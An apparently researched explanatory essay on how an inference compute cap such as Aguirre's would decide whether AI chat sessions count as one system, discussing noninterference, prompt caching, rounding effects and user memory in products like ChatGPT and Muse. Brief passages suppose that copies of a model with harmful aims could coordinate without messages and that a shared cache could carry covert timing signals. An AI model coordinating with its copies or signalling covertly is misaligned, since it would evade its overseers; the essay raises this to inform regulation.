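# Memory, continual learning and the independence of AI sessions under inference compute caps

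## Why it matters whether AI sessions are counted together

An inference cap is a proposed legal limit on how fast one artificial intelligence (AI) system may compute. Like related proposals, it would hold back the most dangerous kinds of AI by limiting the computing power, or "compute", that goes into them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out a detailed version in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025).

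An inference compute cap needs a rule for what counts as one system. The rule is easy to write for a single program on a single machine, but harder for chatbots and AI agents, because one model may serve millions of people at once, each in a separate conversation. A regulator could measure each conversation separately or add them all up, and the results would differ by a factor of millions. The better method depends a good deal on whether the conversations affect one another, which they do not in the simplest kind of AI service.

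### How a language model works

A language model is a very large mathematical function that turns text into more text. Its responses depend on its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers. Aguirre explains that training tweaks the weights over and over so that the network improves its score at one or more tasks. The developer then saves the weights and puts the model into service. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Ordinary inference uses the weights but does not change them.

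The other ingredient is the context, the text a model works from when it produces an output. In a chatbot this includes the company's standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents the user has added and the model's own replies so far. The chips use the weights and the context to calculate which word or part of a word (a "token") is likely to come next. Software picks one and adds it to the end of the context, and the calculation starts again. Producing a page of text takes several hundred rounds.

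A session is one continuous exchange or task run between a model and a user or program, with its own context. It might be a person asking for a recipe or a program having the model repair software for several hours. Within a session, the model can use earlier information because it stays in the context. If the user mentions a nut allergy in the first message, the model can take account of it in its tenth reply.

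A basic language model retains nothing about the allergy after the session ends. Its weights have not changed, and the next session starts from its own context. Article II of the draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise lists prompting as an example of a method that does not change a trained model's parameters, a term that includes the weights. Two strangers who use such a model at the same moment may even share a chip, but what one of them types has no effect on what the other reads.

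Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. The draft treaty lists Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip at 990 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15 (a 1 followed by 15 zeros).

Producing a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight in use. If a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and writes 100 tokens a second, one session runs at about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of the top speed of one H100. Real models vary widely around that figure, but it is good enough to compare with the cap.

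### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and "full" artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a single system that combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence. The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes two hard limits for governments to impose. The training cap limits the total compute that goes into any model output, including the model's training, to 10^27 FLOP. The inference cap limits the rate at which a system computes its outputs to 10^20 FLOP/s. Governments could adjust both figures later. Under the scheme in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a model that exceeds either cap is illegal to train or deploy until an international agreement lifts the cap.

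Aguirre would require companies to report their compute at 10^18 FLOP/s, which he notes is very roughly 1,000 H100s doing inference. About 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, costing some $5 million, would provide the same compute. The cap is a hundred times higher, or around 100,000 H100s. Clusters of that size already exist. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* put Elon Musk's Colossus cluster in Tennessee, then the largest in the world, at 200,000 high-end chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, using data from the research group Epoch AI. If each ran only as fast as an H100, the total would still be about two hundred times the cap.

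A cluster running at the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would take 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, to reach the limit of 10^27 operations.

Aguirre argues for limiting compute, rather than what AI can do, because nobody can write a precise legal limit on the abilities of software whose behaviour is hard to predict. He calls compute a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk, but one that regulators can measure and verify. Compute also depends on scarce hardware. One company makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, another manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and only a few design them. Those companies could build controls into the hardware, such as a list of the other chips that each chip may connect to, or a limit on how fast a model runs.

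There is good evidence that more training compute makes models more capable. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites scaling laws, which describe how models regularly improve with more data, parameters and training compute. The case for a speed limit is different because, in Aguirre's summary, the training cap keeps AI from becoming too powerful, while the operating cap keeps it from acting too quickly. He expects superintelligent systems to run hundreds of times faster than people and to combine into groups much larger and more effective than any group of humans.

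That last concern affects how sessions should be counted. Ten thousand sessions that pool their findings might form the kind of aggregate Aguirre fears, but ten thousand strangers asking for recipes do not, even if they use the same amount of compute. A model does not become more capable because more people use it, so the rate cap tracks the danger best when the compute it counts goes to sessions that are in some sense working together.

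Aguirre concedes that his scheme is far from a full solution to AI governance, and that unless the caps are quite low, they probably would not stop an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. As chips get faster, a fixed cap will apply to smaller and smaller clusters, eventually perhaps to single chips. Better algorithms, however, make the cap less restrictive, because they need less compute for the same ability. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed that trend, a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train would take about 10^25 five years later. He accepts that governments might then have to lower the caps or replace them with rules based on risk or capability. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance.

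### What "connected" leaves open

Those objections are mostly about whether the numbers are right, but it is also unclear what the inference cap applies to. Aguirre would limit the inference that "an AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)" can perform, and "connected" could plausibly mean at least three things.

It could refer to the parts of one product. Many AI services combine a main model with a search tool, a safety filter and perhaps a second model that checks the answers. These all contribute to the same reply, and hardly anyone would dispute that they form one system.

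It could also refer to how the hardware is connected. Aguirre defines some enforcement measures this way, calling in the appendixes for stricter verification of any "high-speed-interconnected cluster" capable of 10^18 FLOP/s. On this reading, all users' sessions on the same cluster count toward the same total, even if they are unrelated.

Alternatively, two sessions could be counted together if information from one can change the output of the other. Aguirre's accounting method is closer to this approach because it uses what he calls the compute causal graph, which consists of all the computations whose results could have changed a given output.

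The choice between these readings can decide whether a service is legal. A company might serve one model from 20 separate data centres, each with 20,000 H100s running at full speed. If compute is counted by cluster, each site runs at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a fifth of the cap. If it is counted by information flow, the total depends on what the sessions share. If every session can use records left by all the others, the whole service might count as one system running at 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, four times the cap. If they share only the fixed weights, the largest unit is a single session, which is far below the cap.

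Aguirre does not seem to want to shut down mass-market AI. In a later chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he expects that training and inference in smaller models will still need huge amounts of hardware under the caps. But this does not settle whether sessions should be counted together, since even a small model can reach any total rate of computation if enough people use it at once.

### Other proposals

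Other policy drafts offer little help with the definition, mainly because few of them limit inference. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, records a disagreement over whether compute thresholds should cover only a model's initial training or also its later improvement and use. Of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026, only Aguirre's and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, set a strict ceiling in FLOP/s. *A Narrow Path* sets its ceiling at 10^19 FLOP/s and requires operators to have a licence above 10^17. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, uses the same licensing threshold for cloud providers and data centres. A regulator that applies the threshold to a whole facility can ignore what passes between one customer's session and another's.

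The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, proposes stricter limits on training than Aguirre does, but looser limits on use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's figure. Inspectors would monitor AI chips, starting by checking whether they are running existing models or training new ones. Under Article V of *If Anyone Builds It*, monitored data centres could keep running old models.

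The connection test in the companion article on definitions applies only to chips. Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if more than 25 gigabits per second can pass between the machines that house them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The third condition comes closest to what an inference cap would need, but it does not specify whether conversations with a million customers count as one workload or as separate workloads.

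A newer proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), explicitly addresses one kind of link between sessions, which arises when customer sessions feed into the training of later models. Under the proposal, AI companies would publish how they divide their compute and shift it away from research that makes AI more capable. They would not have to limit serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51% of compute in the paper's example of a company that slows down. But customer sessions that feed into training would be logged separately and counted towards the capabilities total. In the example without a slowdown, these sessions use 2% of the company's compute. Because the proposal sorts compute by purpose, it does not define how many sessions make up one system, but it does show that a regulator could treat sessions differently according to where their contents go.

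So it is still not settled what counts as one system under the inference cap. The illustrative session above runs at 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, one five-millionth of Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. If sessions are independent, a company can run as many as its chips allow without any one of them coming close to the cap. If links join sessions into one system, five million running at once would reach the cap, and a popular service may exceed it. It remains to be decided what kind of link would join them, and how strong it would have to be.

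## What it means for two sessions to be independent

Two sessions are independent if nothing that happens in either can change what the model produces in the other. Computer security has an exact version of this idea called noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed in 1982. One party does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs the other sees afterwards. Engineers later used this property to specify and check military computers that hold information at several levels of secrecy.

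### A test for independence

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) treats a computer as a machine that starts in a fixed state and receives actions from several parties. Each action can change the machine's state and returns an output to the party that took it. Party A interferes with party B if deleting all of A's actions from a sequence and rerunning the machine from the start changes any of B's outputs. One successful trial does not prove noninterference, because B's outputs have to match for every sequence of actions the parties could take.

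The test Rushby describes also applies to chatbots. Each session is a party, its actions are the messages and documents that go into it, and its outputs are the model's replies. Suppose the user in session A mentions a nut allergy. A does not interfere with session B if B's replies would be the same had A never taken place, or had A's user typed anything else. The two sessions are independent if B does not interfere with A either.

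Chatbot software usually picks each token partly at random, so B's reply could differ between two runs even if A had no effect on it. The test therefore has to use the same random numbers in both runs or compare the probabilities of the possible replies.

The test also keeps B's own inputs when it removes A's actions. If someone copies an answer from session A and pastes it into session B, the pasted text is one of B's actions, so it stays in the sequence. A person who carries information between sessions therefore does not make them interfere in Rushby's sense, which covers only paths inside the machine.

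Those paths can be indirect. Rushby describes an encryption controller that receives readable messages on one side and sends them out to a network on the other. The body of each message must go through the encryption unit, while the address goes around it through a bypass. The incoming side therefore affects the outgoing side only through those two components. An inspector checking whether an action respects such a rule has to follow everything that happens after it, because an intermediary may pass on its effects later. Similarly, a regulator of AI services who looked only for messages sent directly from one session to another would miss influence that passes through a saved note, a shared database or a training run.

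### Common causes and communication

Sessions can behave alike without affecting one another. Two strangers who ask the same model the same question often get nearly the same answer, including the same mistakes.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the general pattern in a 1956 book. If two events occur together more often than chance would predict, either one causes the other or some earlier event causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the example of a barometer, whose mercury often drops before a storm because a fall in air pressure causes both the drop and the storm.

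In an example from Reichenbach, with numbers from the encyclopedia, the two leads in a theatre troupe eat at the same restaurants, and the food is bad one night in ten. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10% chance otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Yet when the food is known to be bad, learning that one actor is ill does not change the other's chance of being ill, which remains 80%. In Reichenbach's phrase, the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

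Shared weights work like the shared restaurant. If training has left a model with the wrong date for a battle, a million sessions may repeat it. But one session's reply does not help predict another's for someone who already knows the weights and each session's context. Deleting one session would not correct the date in the others.

Communication is different because a change in one session changes the other. If session A saves a wrong date to a file and session B reads it, B would not have the error without A. A regulator cannot reliably tell the two cases apart by comparing outputs, since both produce matching errors. The regulator has to inspect the software, or alter one session and see whether the other changes.

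A common cause can still be dangerous, because if a model has harmful aims, every copy may have them, and the copies might even coordinate without exchanging messages. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both walk to the railway station because each expects the other to think of it. Copies of one model are well placed to guess each other's choices in this way.

Sessions of the same model cannot pool discoveries through their shared weights. If one of ten thousand sessions finds a flaw in a bank's software, the others gain nothing from the discovery until they receive it. Shared weights are therefore a good reason to test and restrict a model, but a weaker reason to add up the speed of all its sessions.

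### Senses of "the same AI"

AI safety researchers use "the same AI" in several senses, which often apply at once. Some senses describe a common cause and others a form of communication.

| What two outputs share | Example | Common cause or communication |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Two strangers use the same chatbot | Common cause |
| Context | One request contains the answer to another | Communication, unless both contexts merely contain the same fixed text |
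| Activations | A model writes a program, then reviews it in the same conversation | Communication within the conversation; a common cause if two sessions only have the same opening |
| Memory | Two agents use the same searchable notes | Communication, if one can read what the other writes |
| Reward | Two copies solve parts of a maths problem and receive a joint score in training | Common cause, once the weights are fixed |
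| Role in training | Two debaters learn under the same rules, and a judge under different ones | Common cause |

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the chips calculate from the text to produce the next token. A reward is a score that a model receives in training.

Sharing weights is also a matter of degree. Developers often train several specialised models from one base model, and may use one of them to monitor another. The two have different weights but share most of their training, so they may miss the same problems.

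For the purposes of an inference cap, sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for two sessions to be linked. Models from two rival companies have no weights in common, but they can communicate by taking turns in a single conversation. Two strangers' chats with a single model use the same weights without communicating. Shared weights don't imply a shared reward either, since one model can play three characters in a game, each with its own reward.

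While a model's weights stay fixed, they are only a common cause of what happens in its sessions. If a company updates the weights using earlier sessions, those sessions can affect later ones through the weights.

### Aguirre's definitions

Aguirre's compute causal graph is based on a similar test, but for computations instead of parties. It is the set of computations that could have changed a given output. According to the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, it includes the calculations that produced the output, those that prepared the model's input, and all of the model's training. If another AI model wrote some of the training data, that model's computations count too, and so on back to the point where a human significantly changed the material.

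Aguirre then defines three quantities:

- Training Compute is the total computation in the causal graph of a neural network, including data preparation and any later fine-tuning.
- Output Compute is the total in the causal graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every network that contributed to it.
- Inference Compute Rate is the increase in Output Compute from one output to the next, divided by the time between them.

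For example, a hypothetical model has 10^11 active parameters (the weights it uses for each token) and took 10^26 FLOP to train. It needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and a session produces 50 tokens a second, half the speed in the earlier illustration.

The Output Compute of any token is the 10^26 FLOP used in training plus the compute the session has used so far. The next token adds 2 × 10^11 FLOP and arrives a fiftieth of a second later. Subtracting one token's total from the next cancels the training compute, so the Inference Compute Rate is 10^13 FLOP/s.

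Linking two sessions changes how much computation counts toward a token. Suppose a second session has worked on a problem for an hour at the same speed, using 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP, and has saved its conclusions. When the first session reads them, all that work enters the causal graph of its next token. If that token still arrives a fiftieth of a second after the last, the rate for that moment is 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 180,000 times the usual rate and enough to pass Aguirre's reporting threshold. Averaged over the hour, the same work adds only 10^13 FLOP/s. Aguirre does not discuss this case or specify an averaging period. A usable standard would need to specify one, because otherwise a session could exceed the cap for an instant just by opening a long report.

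He does offer approximations. For a network running at a steady rate, the Inference Compute Rate is roughly the total speed of the cluster that runs it. This works well if the whole cluster is producing one connected series of outputs, but badly if it is serving thousands of strangers, because one stranger's reply is not in the causal graph of another's. Under the definition, each session's rate would be 10^13 FLOP/s, even if the whole cluster ran at 10^18.

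The figure that applies depends on what the regulator assumes when it lacks proof. Aguirre wants it to assume a connection. An earlier computation counts if it could have affected a later one through some physical path, unless there is "a clear reason to believe" that the two are independent. Two chats in the same data centre nearly always have such a path between them, since they use the same network and perhaps the same chips. The company would then have to show that the chats are independent.

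Aguirre does not give examples of a clear reason, but security research suggests one. Rushby's unwinding theorem shows that noninterference can be established by checking single steps. The engineer first groups together all the machine states that look the same to a given session. States in the same group must give that session the same output. If the same action occurs in two states from one group, the resulting states must also look alike to the session. An action by any session that is supposed to be separate must not change how the machine's state looks to the given session. If all three conditions hold, no sequence of actions, however long, can carry information from the separate sessions to the given one.

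A company could in principle use this method to show that its serving software isolates customers from one another, without testing every combination of conversations. But the proof would only be as good as its description of the machine. If the description leaves out response times, the proof does not rule out leaks through timing. Serving software is also large and changes often, so a regulator might have to settle for an audit of which files and databases each session can read.

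### Links have a direction and a date

Aguirre's presumption covers only earlier computations, because a session cannot depend on a later one. When two sessions overlap, the same rule applies at each moment, so each session can depend only on what the other has already computed.

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) set out the standard way to reason about independence. Lamport considers several processes that run separately and exchange messages. Event A "happened before" event B if A came earlier in the same process, or if A was the sending of a message and B was its receipt. If A happened before B and B before C, then A happened before C. The relation holds exactly when the first event could have affected the second. If neither event happened before the other, Lamport calls them concurrent, regardless of their clock times.

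Suppose session A runs from 9:00 to 10:00 and session B from 9:30 to 11:00. A saves a note at 9:45, and B reads it at 10:15. B's output after 10:15 can depend on anything that happened in A up to 9:45, but not on A's last fifteen minutes. Nothing in A depends on B. If a third session, C, reads a file that B writes at 10:30, then C may also depend on A, even though A and C never exchanged anything directly. If C reads only A's original note, B and C both depend on A but not on each other.

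Lamport counts only messages that processes actually send. He contrasts this with the theory of relativity, which orders events by the messages that could be sent. Aguirre's presumption is closer to relativity, since a possible path counts as a connection until someone rules it out. If a million sessions could read a store but only ten did, the store joins ten sessions on Lamport's approach and potentially a million on Aguirre's. Counting actual messages requires reliable logs of what each session read and wrote, whereas counting possible ones requires only a description of who has access.

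Putting sessions into linked groups is simpler than tracing every dependency. A linked group is a set of sessions joined to one another by links, and a regulator that counts links would add up the compute of the whole group. This method ignores the direction of the links, so in the example above, A would belong to the same group as B and C even though nothing they do can affect it.

The timing of a link still matters because the cap limits the rate of compute use. A session that ended last month uses no compute today, even if a session running now depends on it. So whether two linked sessions ever run at the same time depends partly on the link's delay, which is the time an effect takes to pass from one session to the other.

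### How large a linked group must be

The invented model also shows how many sessions would have to be linked for a group to reach the cap. In this model, each session runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, and the service handles 30 million sessions at once.

| Group whose sessions are linked | Sessions running at once | Combined rate (FLOP/s) | Compared with the cap of 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single session | 1 | 10^13 | One ten-millionth |
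| One user's parallel agents | 10 | 10^14 | One millionth |
| One company's agents | 10,000 | 10^17 | One thousandth |
| The whole service | 30 million | 3 × 10^20 | Three times |

In this example, a group of linked sessions reaches the cap at ten million sessions. A user whose ten agents share a memory is far below it, and so is a company whose 10,000 agents all work from one database. Whether a link matters depends on how many sessions it joins, and here only links that join at least a third of the service's sessions matter.

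The scale of the example is realistic. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's interface for outside developers handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 530 million a second. The hypothetical service produces roughly three times as many, at 1.5 billion a second. If each of Google's tokens took 2 × 10^11 FLOP, that traffic alone would require about 10^20 FLOP/s, which is roughly the cap. This is not an estimate of Google's compute, since its models differ in size and a token may take much more or much less compute than in the example.

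The conclusion that only service-wide links matter is less certain for larger models, faster agents or lower caps. A model with ten times as many active parameters, running ten times as fast, would use 10^15 FLOP/s per session. At that rate, 100,000 linked agents would reach the cap, and a very large company might run that many. Under the lower ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path*, the original model would need only a million linked sessions to reach the cap.

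### Sessions that share processing

Some sessions reuse each other's calculations without exchanging any content. Many businesses start every session with the same long instructions, such as descriptions of their products and how to handle complaints. To avoid processing that text from scratch each time, AI companies save the results and reuse them, a technique called prompt caching.

According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the cache stores the intermediate values that a model calculates for each token in the opening part of a prompt. The model uses these values when it processes later tokens. Another session can use them only if its prompt starts with exactly the same text and settings. The model then processes the rest of the prompt and generates a new reply as usual.

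Suppose sessions A and B start with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, and B reuses the values the model saved for them during A. Without A, the model would have calculated the same values in B and given the same replies. What A's user typed after the instructions doesn't affect those values, because the model processes each token using only the tokens before it. Reusing a matching opening therefore preserves the model's behaviour exactly, as *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out.

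Aguirre's definition gives the same answer, even though B's reply depends on a calculation made during A, since an error in the saved values could change the reply. B's causal graph includes that calculation but not the rest of session A. In the invented model, the shared opening takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP, which B would otherwise have had to perform itself. B's Output Compute is therefore the same with or without the cache, and there is no reason to add A's speed to B's.

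The cache does affect B in one way, by making its reply start sooner. Gu and colleagues used this to test 17 AI providers for caching in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another, and compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, at least one model's cache was shared among all customers, so one customer could in principle find out whether another had recently sent a particular text. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the results.

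OpenAI no longer shares caches between organisations, and it lets developers keep their own customers' caches separate. T-Systems' *Prefix caching* describes a service in which only requests that use the same access key share a cache by default, but a customer can extend sharing to a whole organisation or to everyone who uses the model.

Under a strict reading of noninterference, a faster reply counts as a different output, so a shared cache is a link. One program could even signal to another by caching an agreed text, which the other would detect by timing its own request for that text. But each test gives only a yes or no about text the second program already has, so the link can carry far less information than a shared file.

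Sharing hardware can also change the words a model produces. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives zero, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. AI servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference may be enough to change which one the software picks, and the rest of the reply can then differ too.

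Deleting a stranger's session could change someone else's reply, even though the reply would contain nothing the stranger had typed. With fewer sessions on the server, the batch size can change, which can alter the order of additions and therefore the rounding errors. Engineers can remove this effect by fixing the order of additions for every batch size. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes serving software that does this. Without that precaution, a rule that treated any possible change in output as a link would link all the sessions in a batch because of rounding errors. An inference cap that counts links therefore needs to ignore those below a minimum capacity.

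## Memory that follows one user

User memory links sessions much more strongly than a shared cache or a rounding error does, because it copies readable facts from one session into another. The company stores information from an account's sessions and supplies it to that account's later ones. For example, a user who mentions a nut allergy in one chat can ask for a cake recipe in a later chat and get one without almonds.

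### How ChatGPT's memory works

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. In the first version, called saved memories, the model wrote short notes during a conversation, often because the user asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish. When she later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. An OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2024) that the feature would hold a couple of thousand tokens, or roughly three pages.

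Saved memories left out anything the model had not written down at the time, and they went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which goes through an account's past chats and works out what may be useful later. Paying customers got it first. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a redesigned version from June 2026, which also revises its notes as time passes. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to say that the user went there, and ChatGPT goes back to suggesting restaurants near the user's home.

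The software adds text to the new session's context without changing the model's weights, and the model processes that text along with the user's messages. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) cites an investigation by Johann Rehberger, which indicated that the software kept a detailed summary of past conversations and inserted it into every new chat. Willison had first guessed that ChatGPT was searching his old chats. When he got ChatGPT to print his own summary, it included his home town, his fondness for pelicans and the percentage of his chats that had used each model.

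Willison also discovered the effect by accident when he gave ChatGPT a photograph of his neighbourhood to see whether it could work out where the photograph was taken. He then realised that it could get his location from earlier chats, and had to start the experiment again. By the test in the previous section, his old and new sessions were not independent.

By late 2026 memory could draw on more than chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources. MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* describes a feature for Mac owners that turns what they do on their computers into text files that later sessions can use. ChatGPT searches the user's history for relevant material only when that is likely to improve the answer. It may list its sources below the reply, but OpenAI warns that the list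 can be incomplete, so an inspector could not rely on it to find every earlier session that had affected the reply.

ChatGPT's memory still loses a good deal between sessions. OpenAI tests recall with questions that the model can answer well only if it uses a fact about the user. The Decoder gives success rates of 41.5% for the 2024 system, 67.9% for 2025 and 82.8% for 2026, so even the newest version fails about one time in six. It does worse at following preferences, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) puts that score at 71.3%, up from 55.3% a year earlier. These are OpenAI's own tests, but they suggest that the link between a user's sessions is getting stronger quickly.

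### Chats that do not use memory

Users can cut the link, and some settings cut it in only one direction.

| Type of chat | Can earlier chats affect it? | Can it affect later chats? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, memory on | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary chat, personalised | Yes | No |
| Temporary chat, unpersonalised | No | No |
| Locked chat | Yes | Not while it stays locked |
| Chat in a project with its own memory | Only those in the project | Only those in the project |
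| Ordinary chat, memory off | No | Not unless the user turns memory back on |

Turning memory off leaves the old chats in the account, and if the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them. A chat that has no effect on other chats now could therefore affect later ones. A temporary chat becomes an ordinary one if the user saves it.

ChatGPT keeps saved memories separately from the chats they came from, so a user who wants to remove a fact has to delete both, along with any file or app that contains it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. OpenAI also makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off. An unpersonalised temporary chat is therefore almost, but not fully, independent of the user's other sessions.

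### Other assistants and personal agents

Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini gained similar features in 2025. Claude builds a summary from a user's past chats and keeps a separate one for each project, while Gemini can refer to earlier chats to personalise its replies. Both also offer private or temporary chats that are not added to memory.

Personal agents rely on memory more heavily because they keep working between conversations. OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot has its own computer in the cloud, starts with context from the user's ChatGPT memory and learns how the user likes to work. Users can also text their dots, which use the same memory over text as in the app.

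Meta's agent, Muse, also runs on a separate virtual machine for each person. A virtual machine is a section of a data-centre computer that behaves like its own computer. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that no one else's agent can reach it. Muse stores the user's data there, and the user can tell Muse to forget particular things. TIME examined Muse's internal instructions for *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) and found that Muse updates its files every hour and analyses the day's conversations every night. The files cover the user's goals and habits, as well as friends and relatives who may never have used Muse.

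### What kind of link memory is

User memory links the sessions of a single account, passes information from earlier sessions to later ones, and does so through text. Each of these features limits how much user memory matters for an inference cap.

The companies deliberately keep each account's memory separate. OpenAI's phone apps let a person stay signed in to two accounts, but each keeps its own chats and memory, according to the *ChatGPT release notes*. Colleagues can each use their own ChatGPT to edit a shared document, and sharing it does not give anyone else access to the owner's memory.

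The delay varies. A saved memory can be ready for the next chat, but a background summary has to wait for the next update, which may take an hour in Muse's case. Two chats that a person has open at the same time often won't affect each other, though both will affect the chats that person starts tomorrow.

The original store held about 2,000 tokens. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 200,000, a token can carry at most about 18 bits of information, and the whole store less than 5 kilobytes. OpenAI no longer sets a separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can use from past chats. But only the text that the software puts into the new session's context can affect the reply, so much less information can pass into a session than the past chats contain.

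Since a person's linked sessions mostly happen one after another, their compute rates do not add together. Suppose someone uses the hypothetical model from the previous section, which runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, for an hour a day. After a year, memory may link 365 sessions, but only one runs at a time, so their combined rate is still 10^13 FLOP/s.

Without an averaging period, though, Aguirre's Inference Compute Rate would put even this user over the cap for an instant. That year of chats took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. If ChatGPT brings in a summary of them halfway through a new chat, the rate for the next token is 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, more than six times the limit. Averaged over the year, the same compute is only 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or 4% of the rate of a single session.

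### How well the account boundary holds

For a person who chats for an hour a day, the account limits how far memory reaches well enough. This limit is less reliable when information leaves the account by another path, when several people share an account, or when one customer runs a great many sessions.

Muse may already have such a path. TIME found an instruction stating that agents on many virtual machines "teach each other through shared lessons", for example about when reminders are most persuasive. The agents are supposed to remove names and other identifying details first. Meta replied that it uses this information to improve the overall product and does not share it directly between machines.

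That reply doesn't rule out a link between accounts. If a lesson from one person's Muse leads to a change in every Muse, it has affected other people's sessions, even if it went through Meta first. How much this matters depends on what Meta does with the lessons. If employees read them and redesign the product, human work comes between one session and the next, and Aguirre's method stops tracing there. If software distributes the lessons automatically, the boundary between accounts is much weaker, though a tip about reminders still carries far less information than a user's full set of files.

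Email is a less obvious way for information to pass between accounts. Muse can read a user's mail and, with the user's approval, send messages. If one person's Muse writes to a friend whose own Muse reads the message, information from the first account reaches the second even if neither company feature fails. Approving a message does not significantly change its text, and under Aguirre's definition the computation behind it would probably count toward the friend's session. Two agents arranging a dinner are hardly a dangerous system, but the risk would be harder to dismiss if millions of agents negotiated with one another all day.

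#### A household with one account

When a family shares a ChatGPT account, memory can carry information from one person's chats into another's. If the daughter says she is vegetarian, for example, ChatGPT may stop suggesting meat dishes to her father. Family members may not realise this can happen, and it threatens their privacy, particularly if one of them has been asking about an illness or a divorce.

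The effect on an inference cap is negligible. Even if all five members of the household chat at once, they use 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, one two-millionth of the limit. A regulator could treat the household as one user without losing anything important. It is just as harmless for one person to keep separate accounts for work and home, because memory does not join the accounts and together they use very little compute.

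#### A developer with thousands of customers

Many people use a model through an app, without having an account with the company that made the model. The app's developer pays for access, so all of these users' sessions may run under the developer's account. OpenAI offers developers "durable sessions", which let an agent continue a task over many exchanges, and the developer can decide which customer each session belongs to.

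A language-teaching app might have 10,000 students practising at once. If the developer keeps each student's history separate, one student's mistakes have no effect on another's lesson. The account's compute totals 10^17 FLOP/s, spread across 10,000 independent sessions. With ten million students online, the account would reach the cap even though no two students' sessions were linked. Counting by account would then make the same mistake as counting by cluster, which is to add up the compute of independent sessions.

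The developer could instead have the model keep a single file of teaching tips and show it to every student's session. That shared file would link the students' sessions, even though the account and the bill would look the same. The AI company could inspect the text entering each session, but it might not be able to tell which customers' sessions that text came from. If Aguirre's presumption of a connection put the burden of proof only on the AI company, the company would have to rebut it without most of the evidence, which the developer holds.

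#### One user with thousands of agents

The hardest case for the account boundary is a single user running thousands of agents at once, all with access to the same memory. The boundary would still work as intended, since nothing crosses into another account, but the linked group would no longer be small.

Consumer products are still a long way from this. Each person can have only one dot, although OpenAI told Voorhees that it plans to allow several (*OpenAI's Dots*, 2026). For now, he has been moving large projects into separate coding sessions and having his dot manage them. He would like a head dot that coordinates several others and carries findings between teams. ChatGPT's most expensive models can already split a task among several agents that work in parallel.

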